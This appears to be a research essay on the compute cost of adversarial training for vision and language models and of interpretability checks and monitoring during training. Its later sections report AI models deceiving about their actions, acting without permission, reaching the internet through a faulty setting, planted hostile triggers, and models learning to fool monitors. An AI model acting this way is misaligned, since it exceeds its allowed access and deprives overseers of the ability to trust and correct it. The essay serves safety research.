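| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 (CIFAR-100), 6.9 (CIFAR-10) |

The measurements fall between the two formulas. They will be closer to K + 1 when the software calculates the unneeded parameter changes during the attack.

The loss function also affects how much compute adversarial training takes. A popular loss called TRADES trains on the original and the attacked image together. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for TRADES with ten attack steps at 9 times that of standard training. The attack takes as much compute as 21 forward passes and the update as much as 6, for a total of 27 instead of the usual 3.

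None of these formulas depends on the size of the network or the number of images, so PGD training has a constant-factor overhead for a given number of attack steps.

### Reusing the backward pass

An ordinary backward pass stops at the first layer's parameters. Continuing it to the pixels takes little extra work and gives the gradient needed for an attack. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses one backward pass to update both the parameters and the change to the image.

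Each pass gives only one attack step, so the model trains on the same batch of images m times in a row while the attack on them gets stronger. The developer goes through the dataset 1/m as many times to keep the total number of updates the same.

Free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 46.3 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for PGD. On ImageNet, free training with m = 4 reached 43 percent robust accuracy against changes of up to ε = 2, in less than 50 hours on four P100 chips. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training.

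These results suggest a multiplier of almost exactly 1, but they depend on a long baseline run. The standard CIFAR-10 run made about 200 passes through the dataset, so free training could cut seven-eighths of them without losing much accuracy. Free training also did less well against larger perturbations. On ImageNet with ε = 4, two-step PGD reached 36.3 percent robust accuracy and free training 31.8 percent, though PGD took about 3.5 times as long.

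### Attacking in a single step

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM, which other researchers had dismissed because models trained on it still failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter started each attack from a random point in the allowed range and took a step of 1.25ε. Each update needs one backward pass for the attack and another for the parameters, so it takes about as much compute as two ordinary updates.

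They also sped up all the methods they compared by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over the run. The table gives the time each method needed to reach 45 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti chip.

| Method | Passes through the dataset | Seconds per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free training, each batch repeated 8 times | 10 | 105 | 17.4 |
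| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Free training saved nothing here. It processes each batch eight times, as does seven-step PGD, with seven attack steps and one update. Free training could therefore save only by making fewer passes through the dataset, and the better learning-rate schedule had already cut PGD to ten passes, with none left to remove.

The times also support the K + 1 count. One pass over the dataset takes 13.1 seconds in free training, which should be close to the time for ordinary training. A pass takes 8.0 times as long with seven-step PGD and 1.9 times as long with FGSM.

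On the same chip, the original PGD code from Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes, nearly 800 times as long as the new FGSM run. Replacing seven attack steps with one accounts for a factor of only 2.8. The remaining factor of 284 comes from a different network, fewer passes over the data and faster arithmetic. These changes can also speed up ordinary training, so training time fell far more than the overhead of adversarial training relative to ordinary training.

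FGSM training reached 43 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 2 in 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Free training took 52 hours on the same machine, or 39 with lower-precision arithmetic.

The 45 percent target favours FGSM, the quicker method. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer on CIFAR-10, PGD reached 50.7 percent robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while their best FGSM run reached 46.1 percent in 12 minutes. They describe FGSM as just as effective as PGD, but by these figures it achieves most of the robustness in about a sixth of the time.

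### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail completely after a small change in its settings. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unaltered image, or raised the step size to 2ε, robust accuracy ended at zero. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting because a model that has been gaining robustness loses all of it within a few hundred updates.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the dataset, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. A developer who tested only against FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

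FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss rises in a straight line across the allowed range, so that the gradient points the same way throughout. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, which is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The model had learned to curve the loss so that FGSM's single step no longer led to a damaging image, although such images remained close by.

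*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection is narrow after catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on changes of size 8 did well against FGSM changes of size 6 but badly against changes of size 2.

A random start only delays FGSM's collapse to larger values of ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the range in which FGSM works from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was still zero at ε = 10. The random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 did almost as well, at 45.4 percent compared with 45.6 percent. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger values of ε.

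The remedies differ greatly in how much compute they take:

- **Stopping early.** The developer regularly runs PGD on a small batch and stops training when robust accuracy drops. This takes little compute but leaves a weaker model. At ε = 16, it gave 22.2 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for ten-step PGD.
- **Penalising bent gradients.** GradAlign, the method Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a term to the loss that keeps nearby gradients aligned. It prevented the collapse in all their CIFAR-10 tests but made training about three times as slow as FGSM. That is about six times as slow as ordinary training, which removes most of the saving over seven-step PGD.
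- **Adjusting the step size.** SORA estimates how bent the loss is from gradients that training already calculates, and shortens the next attack step when necessary. Teymourian and colleagues report very little extra compute.

SORA matters mainly because older remedies often fail on datasets other than the ones researchers developed them on. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a model trained with N-FGSM, which adds more random noise to the attack, had 1.9 percent robust accuracy, compared with 35.5 percent for SORA. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.5 percent and SORA 18.6 percent. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings throughout. For some older methods, they searched for settings that worked on PathMNIST and either found none or found ones that did much worse on other datasets.

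Such searches count toward the overhead. A developer who tries five settings of a method with a multiplier of 2 uses as much compute as ten ordinary runs, which is more than a single run of seven-step PGD. A method that works with fixed settings can therefore take less compute overall than one that has a lower multiplier per update but needs tuning. But Teymourian and colleagues treat PGD and TRADES as the upper limit for what single-step methods can achieve, so the extra attack steps still had some value in 2026.

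### Paying for more robustness

A robust classifier can need more than twice the compute of an ordinary one even when each update takes only twice as much. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be much larger because they have to learn more complicated boundaries between classes. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, a larger network raised the robust accuracy of free training on ImageNet with ε = 4 from 31.8 to 36.0 percent, nearly matching the smaller network trained with two-step PGD, but took 2.4 times as long to train. The higher accuracy therefore required extra compute for either a stronger attack or a larger network.

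Robust training also needs more data. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few, so researchers generate more with image models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks on up to 100 million generated images each and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the network and the dataset. For perfect-quality images, it has the form

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

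N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. The formula implies that a developer should increase the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

Networks chosen with this law matched the previous record for robust accuracy with 20 percent less compute. The best one reached 73.7 percent, about 3 points above the previous record. It trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, and used more than 10²¹ FLOP.

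By a rough calculation, the attack steps raised the record run's compute much less than its larger network and additional images did. Adversarial training in these experiments took about 7,800 FLOP per parameter per image, because an image network applies each parameter at many positions. Ordinary training would take about a ninth of that, or 870. At that rate, training a 53-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, or 10 million images, would use about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The record run used more than 2,000 times as much. The attack and the TRADES loss account for a factor of 9, and the larger network and additional images for a factor of more than 240.

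### The distance to human performance

The record network still misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images, which were tiny pictures from ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips. That is close to a billion times the compute of the record run.

Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent however much compute a developer uses. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.5 percent, close to the predicted limit. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced what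 looked like an object from another class.

Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from the invalid images in the test. But removing them raises the network's score to 79.5 percent and the human score to 96.5 percent, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

The figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is much less certain than the multipliers for attack steps. It extrapolates a curve for one family of networks on one dataset to about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. A better architecture or training algorithm could change the figure greatly. The human benchmark comes from three people who worked on the project. The estimate is more useful as evidence that scaling up these methods alone will not work than as a forecast of the compute a robust classifier will eventually need.

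More recent work on other models also finds slow gains from scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the success rate of attacks fell by 3.2 percent with ten times as much data and by 13.4 percent with a model ten times as large. On this pattern, each further reduction of the same size requires another tenfold increase. Most of the variation came from data quality, architecture and training objective, so better methods may help more than additional compute. The study did not measure how much compute adversarial training adds.

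A developer can reach about 45 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with roughly twice the compute of ordinary training. No one has a method that reaches human-level robustness at a known multiple of that compute, even though the attacker can only change an image's colours slightly, while someone attacking a language model can choose any input.

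## Adversarial training of language models

A program that searches for text that makes a language model fail has to test many candidates, each with its own forward pass, because it can't follow the gradient in small steps. The gradient may show which direction to move a word's internal representation, but usually no word matches the new representation. An image attack can take small steps because a slight change to a pixel's colour still gives a valid image.

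Some methods, such as R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024), search through text anyway. Others avoid the search by altering the model's internal vectors. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. PGD can adjust these numbers in small steps, much as it does with pixels, although the altered embeddings rarely correspond to real text.

### Computation per update

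*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts the forward and backward passes in R2D2 and in the paper's own embedding method, CAPO.

| | R2D2 (text) | CAPO (embeddings) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 129 |
| Passes per update | 82,816 | 1,536 | 54 |
| Updates in the run | 2,000 | 360 | 5.6 |
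| Passes in the whole run | 166 million | 0.55 million | 300 |
| Seconds per update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 490 |

R2D2 trains on 256 examples per update, but 82,816 passes are enough to generate only about 32 new attacks. It saves computation by reusing most attacks across several updates. The time per update probably exaggerates the difference, because 2,000 updates at that speed would take 871 GPU-hours, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 GPU-hours.

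Embedding attacks bring the multiplier back to the range seen with image classifiers. CAPO uses ten attack steps, which would give a multiplier between 7.7 and 11 under the image formulas. Xhonneux and colleagues say these steps made training take about ten times as long. A version with one step was about as robust but slightly less useful on ordinary tasks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also altered the vectors in the model's intermediate layers, a method called latent adversarial training. In their comparison, embedding and latent attacks took 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Plain refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests without using attacks.

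The extra compute made the model clearly more resistant to attacks. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, latent training cut the success rate from 14.3 to 3.3 percent for an attack that automatically rewrites requests, and from 3.9 to 0.9 percent for a text-search attack.

Latent training used 729 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, probably because a text search can test many candidates in parallel, which makes fuller use of the chips. The GPU-hour ratio is more relevant to a developer who pays for chips by the hour.

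A multiplier of 9 also adds little compute compared with pretraining, because the baseline is a short fine-tuning run. Apart from R2D2, every run by Sheshadri and colleagues took less than 12 hours on one chip. Even if the chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each of these runs would use at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1 percent of the compute needed to pretrain a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

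Further savings are possible but modest. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the compute in latent training. They ran the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, and trained only about 0.01 percent as many parameters. Together these changes cut compute per step by 29.6 percent, with a moderate loss of robustness. Even an attack that took no compute would reduce the total only to about a third, because the rest of the update would still be needed.

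### What vector attacks miss

Training a language model on altered embedding vectors gives it incomplete protection against attacks that use real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of how transformers learn from examples. In that model, training against larger changes to the embeddings gives a tighter bound on the errors that attacks on the input can cause.

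*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with paraphrased requests, which take little compute to generate. The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 40 harmful requests. They counted a request as a failure if any of their attacks got a harmful answer. CAT, in the table, is another embedding method from Xhonneux and colleagues.

| Attacks used in training | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Requests that failed |
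|---|---|---|---|
| Text search (R2D2) | 128 (A100) | $192 | 77.5% |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 (A100) | $9 | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings (MixAT) | 2.1 (H200) | $11 | 15% |
| MixAT with 10% text search | 16 (H200) | $80 | 7.5% |

Neither paraphrases nor embedding attacks worked well alone, but together they removed most of the failures at about the same cost. Variety in the attacks therefore mattered more than the amount of compute. R2D2 used the most compute and still left most requests open to at least one attack.

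Adding a text search to only a tenth of the examples made training take almost eight times as long. The researchers tried this on three models, and total failures fell from 22 to 11 out of 120. They think better settings could reduce the roughly eightfold increase in compute.

These models are not equally useful, so the figures don't measure training overhead alone. Before adversarial training, Zephyr answered 98.8 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. MixAT reduced this to 74 percent, and adding the text search reduced it to 56.4 percent. A developer who needed to keep the model as helpful as before might have to spend more on training or accept less robustness.

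Preparing all the attacks in advance would save compute but makes the training less effective. Training only on attacks generated against the original model gave a failure rate of 25 percent on Zephyr, compared with 12.5 percent when the attacks were updated, and 52.5 percent on Llama 3, compared with 25 percent. Each new round of attacks therefore has to wait for the model from the last round.

### The cost of finding rare failures

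A few dozen requests were enough to find the failures in these tests, but the failures that worry alignment researchers most may be extremely rare. If a model fails on one input in N, random sampling takes about N tries on average to find a failure, and about 3N tries for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A developer also needs about 3N tries without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one in N.

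For a model with 10 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens per try, each try takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Looking for a one-in-a-million failure would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.1 percent of the compute for pretraining on 1 trillion tokens. Looking for a one-in-a-billion failure would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, as much as pretraining. These figures exclude the compute for judging the answers, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every change to the model.

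A directed search can find rare failures with much less compute than random sampling. If a search takes as much compute as 2,570 random samples and succeeds half the time, it uses the compute of about 5,100 samples per failure on average, which is less than random sampling needs when failures are rarer than 1 in 5,100. But if training reduces the search's success rate to 0.5 percent, each failure takes the compute of 514,000 samples.

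The same problem affects automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks, the model in training responds and a judge decides whether the attack worked. Assume that each of these three jobs takes one forward pass. If it takes a attempts to find a failure and the model trains on each failure r times, the multiplier over training on ready-made failures is

1 + a/r.

If each failure is used ten times, the multiplier is 1.2 when half the attempts succeed, 11 when 1 percent succeed and 101 when 0.1 percent succeed. This overhead grows without a fixed bound as the model gets safer. One way around this is to train against an overseer's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, without waiting for an actual failure.

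*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) measured how quickly failures get harder to find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and treated every injury it let through as a catastrophe. The classifier went through three rounds of attacks. People wrote the first round by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks for the second, and people wrote the third with a tool that suggested word changes.

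Before the three rounds of adversarial training, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they needed 26 minutes with it and 44 without. Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, though one would expect search time to rise. If it kept doubling every three rounds, each failure would take about 1,000 times as long to find after 30 rounds.

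Adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary text. The researchers had people label about 100,000 randomly chosen continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two afterwards. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The classifier missed so few injuries from the start partly because its threshold was very strict, blocking about a quarter of harmless continuations.

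In one experiment, much of the difficulty of removing a harmful behaviour lay in finding what triggered it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. When half the safety-training prompts included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size. When none did, 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes. The hostile behaviour was stored in added parameters that safety training could counteract but not change, so removal may be easier in other models.

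Vector attacks may help here because they can produce a bad reply without finding the prompt that triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent training made it much easier to remove planted behaviour when they did not know the trigger. But they needed a rough description of the bad reply, which a developer would not have for a failure nobody had imagined.

### Whether the defender has to keep pace

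The same set of experiments provides some evidence suggesting that adversarial training will remain a tiny part of a large model's training compute, and some suggesting that developers will have to use more and more compute as attackers do the same.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied text classifiers, such as spam filters, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some not. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more total FLOP.

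Canale reanalysed these runs to see how the compute a defender needs to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10 percent grows with N, the number of parameters. Including the search for attacks, it grew as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. All the models had trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to N. The defender's compute therefore fell as a percentage of pretraining compute, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for one with 2.6 billion parameters.

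Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, which also favours the defender. However, the smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest only 5, which may have made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle this.

A theoretical result also suggests that the attacks used in training can be shorter than the attacks they protect against. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found that the length of attack a model can resist grows with the square of the length of added text used in training. Doubling the training length would then protect against attacks about four times as long as before.

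The case for rising overhead starts from what happens when attackers also spend more. For every model size, Howe and colleagues found that doubling the defender's compute forced attackers to spend less than twice as much to keep a 2 percent success rate. If the attacker's compute A grows with the defender's compute D as

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1,

then the defender has to increase D in proportion to A^(1/s) to keep up. With s = 0.8, an attacker with 10 times as much compute forces the defender to spend 18 times as much. With s = 0.5, it is 100 times as much. A defence that started at 0.03 percent of pretraining would rise to about 0.5 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. If attackers had 1,000 times as much compute, even s = 0.8 would push the defence to 1.7 times the compute used for pretraining. These values of s are only illustrations.

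Canale's falling share is compatible with the attackers' advantage because Canale kept the attack at a fixed strength. A small share of pretraining is enough to resist a known attack with a limited budget, but it may not be enough against attackers whose budgets grow. Howe and colleagues also found that the balance moved towards the defender as models got larger, and they suggest that attacking might eventually take more compute than defending. This projection is based on classifiers, which are much simpler than a general assistant, and it assumes that the trend continues far beyond the sizes they tested.

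*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much compute attackers needed against three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Whether the larger models resisted attacks better depended on the type of attack.

Unfamiliar attacks are the greatest threat to keeping overhead low. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers of different sizes on random strings, a weak attack. Against a stronger attack, even the best classifier failed 15 percent of the time, missing Canale's 10 percent target. Training against a strong attack did protect against a weaker one, and larger models also resisted fairly well when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to slightly earlier. No model resisted reliably when the attacker put the text at the beginning. Developers may therefore have to run a new search each time attackers find a sufficiently different method, and model size does not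 determine how often that happens.

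## Interpretability checks during training and the cost of failing them

An interpretability check, unlike a search for inputs that make a model fail, could in principle catch a tendency to deceive before any prompt brings it out. Developers need compute and time to build the inspection tools, run them at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), and repeat training when a check fails. They can estimate the first two fairly well in advance, but the third depends on how often the model fails the checks and why.

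### Building and running the tools

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score one property, such as whether a statement is false. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers, has about 3,600 activations per token at the end of each layer, so a probe on one layer needs about 3,600 weights. Training the probe on 10,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly all of which is used to run the model on the texts. Getting the labels is harder, because developers need examples of the behaviour they want to detect.

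A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations, x, as a combination of a few of them:

f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

Here f(x) gives the strength of each pattern, σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between x and x̂ and a penalty for each pattern used. People can often interpret the patterns, which may reveal something nobody thought to label. With d activations and M patterns, the autoencoder has about 2 × d × M parameters.

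For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. They released over 2,000 in total, including versions that use more or fewer patterns at a time. The project used about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of storage and more than 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the autoencoders took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to pretrain a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

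A developer checking one model would need far fewer autoencoders. Training one with 131,000 patterns on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training one for each of the 42 layers would take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3 percent of the compute for that pretraining run.

The table compares the tools for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. The last column assumes the developer runs the tool on every token.

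| Tool | Compute to build | Activations stored | Compute to run, relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.1 gigabytes | 0.00004% |
| Autoencoder on one layer | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 100 tebibytes | 5% |
| Autoencoders on all 42 layers | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 pebibytes | 220% |
| AI agent of the same size that reads each text once | Little, if a suitable model exists | None | 100% |

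Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Storage helps when researchers train many autoencoders on one finished model, but activations change as a model trains. Building a new set for each of ten checkpoints would take about 30 percent of the pretraining compute.

Adapting an existing set of autoencoders should take less than training a new one. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that for this next version, the team trained autoencoders on pretrained models and then fine-tuned those autoencoders for the chat versions. The project still involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters, for models with up to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

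More spending does not guarantee a reliable check. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an autoencoder is, and the Gemma Scope 2 team has since lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools.

AI agents can audit a model by questioning it, reading its transcripts and using probes or autoencoders. If an agent with 10 billion parameters carries out 1,000 investigations and processes 100,000 tokens in each, the audit takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.003 percent of the compute for the example pretraining run. An agent ten times as large would use 0.03 percent. Checking rollouts throughout reinforcement learning takes much more compute.

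OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the compute for running the model) that it covers, though the figure varies substantially between workloads.

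In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts takes about a quarter of the FLOP, so monitoring that adds 20 percent to generation raises the total by 5 percent. The increase in chip time could be larger because generation uses chips less efficiently. If generation takes 70 percent of the chip time, monitoring adds 14 percent. Simple probes would use almost none of the 20 percent, but the investigators could use all of it if a model of the same size read one rollout in five.

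Outside audits also take a lot of staff time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, or 24 person-months, to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Researchers from Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs, and METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Repeating Apollo's assessment at ten checkpoints would take 20 person-years, so frequent checks have to rely mostly on automated tools.

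### Repeating training after a failed check

A training scheme would take too much compute and time if the model rarely passed inspection, even if the inspections themselves took none. Hubinger makes this argument about amplification with intermittent oversight, in which a person periodically inspects the current model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, with that model's help. The scheme would not be training competitive unless training naturally produced models transparent enough to pass. How transparent a model has to be depends on the tools, so better tools could reduce the number of repeated runs.

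Suppose a training run has ten equal stretches with a check after each, and the model passes each check with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the developer returns to the last good checkpoint after each failure, each stretch takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole run takes about 1.11 times as much training as a run without checks.

Restarting from the beginning costs more because the model has to pass all ten checks in one attempt. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the developer needs 2.87 attempts on average. An attempt lasts 6.5 stretches on average, since many fail early. The total is 18.7 stretches instead of 10, a multiplier of 1.87. For n checks and a passing probability of p, the formula is

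(1 − pⁿ) / (n × pⁿ × (1 − p)).

| Chance of passing each of ten checks | Return to the last good checkpoint | Restart from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.87 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 205 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1 billion |

If a run returns to its last checkpoint whenever it fails a check, the expected amount of training is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the chance of passing each check, however many checks there are. If it restarts from the beginning instead, the multiplier grows roughly exponentially with the number of checks. With twenty checks and a 90 percent chance of passing each, the multiplier is 1.11 for returning to the last checkpoint and 3.6 for restarting.

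These figures leave out the compute used by the inspections themselves, which affects how often it makes sense to check. If failures arise at a steady rate during training, the same rate as in the example, more frequent checks mean less training to repeat. If each check takes 0.1 percent of the plain run's compute, going from ten checks to thirty lowers the total multiplier from 1.12 to 1.07. If each takes 3 percent, as a new set of autoencoders might, going from ten checks to six lowers it from 1.44 to 1.41. A tool that takes less compute allows more frequent checks, so it can save more in repeated training than in inspection.

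Continuous monitoring can further reduce how much training must be repeated. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a faulty network setting. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. After such an alert, a developer that saves hourly checkpoints would have to repeat about an hour of training, compared with three days if it ran ten evenly spaced checks in a 30-day run. But the model had already acted by the time it was flagged, and a hidden tendency may produce nothing for a monitor to flag for weeks.

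OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is an example of a failed check, although the tests measured the model's behaviour rather than its internals. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which would avoid repeating pretraining. If reinforcement learning took 20 percent of the total compute, repeating all of it once would bring the total to 1.2 times the original, compared with 2 times for repeating the whole training run.

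### When the same failure returns

The calculation so far treats every failure as bad luck, so another attempt has the same 90 percent chance of passing. But a flawed reward that teaches a model to cheat will probably do so again. Suppose a stretch passes its first check with probability p and, after a failure, passes each retry with probability q. If the developer always returns to the last good checkpoint, the average multiplier is

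1 + (1 − p)/q.

| Chance that a retry passes | Multiplier when 90% of stretches pass the first time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |

If no retry can pass, training never finishes. All four rows have the same first-attempt failure rate, so a developer cannot estimate the overhead from that rate alone.

A retry can also pass by mistake. If a flawed reward always produces a deceptive model and the check misses one such model in ten, the developer will need ten retries on average to get a pass, and the model that passes will still be deceptive. Averaged across all stretches, training will have cost twice as much as a plain run.

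Finding the cause before trying again is therefore better, but it also takes compute. If the fault entered in the third stretch of a ten-stretch run and the check found it only after the eighth, the developer has to repeat six stretches, which raises the multiplier to 1.6. Testing five possible causes by repeating one stretch for each would raise it further, to 2.1.

### Training the model to pass

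Hubinger compares intermittent oversight with relaxed adversarial training, which trains the model throughout to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Intermittent checks leave gaps in which a model could become deceptive and start hiding it before the next inspection. Relaxed adversarial training might prevent deception from developing at all, and it should make the model more likely to pass the overseer's checks, but it needs much more oversight.

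Suppose each evaluation by the overseer takes 20 forward passes and the model trains on 100 million examples. Running 10,000 evaluations at each of ten checks adds 0.7 percent to the training compute. Evaluating the model on 1 percent of the training examples adds 6.7 percent.

The extra oversight is more worthwhile when the model would often have failed without it. If it raises the chance of passing each check from 50 to 90 percent, the total multiplier falls from 2.01 to 1.19. If it raises the chance from 90 to 99 percent, the multiplier falls only from 1.12 to 1.08. Both comparisons assume that the developer returns to the last good checkpoint and that a pass means the same thing under both methods.

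That second assumption may be false. Hubinger warns that a model trained on the overseer's verdict may learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe. Its internals could also become harder to understand, which would make the check less reliable or make the model fail it more often. He suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, and ignores the output's later consequences. Myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but the overseer would still need tools that can detect it.

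Two results from other kinds of training support the warning. The solver in Google DeepMind's debate experiment learned to exploit its judge, and image classifiers have shown catastrophic overfitting. Neither result comes from training a model against an inspection of its internals, so they show that the problem is plausible but not how severe it would be.

OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models recommend that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning. Developers could likewise keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only for checks, though repeatedly retraining models that fail these checks would still favour models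 that happen to fool the tools.

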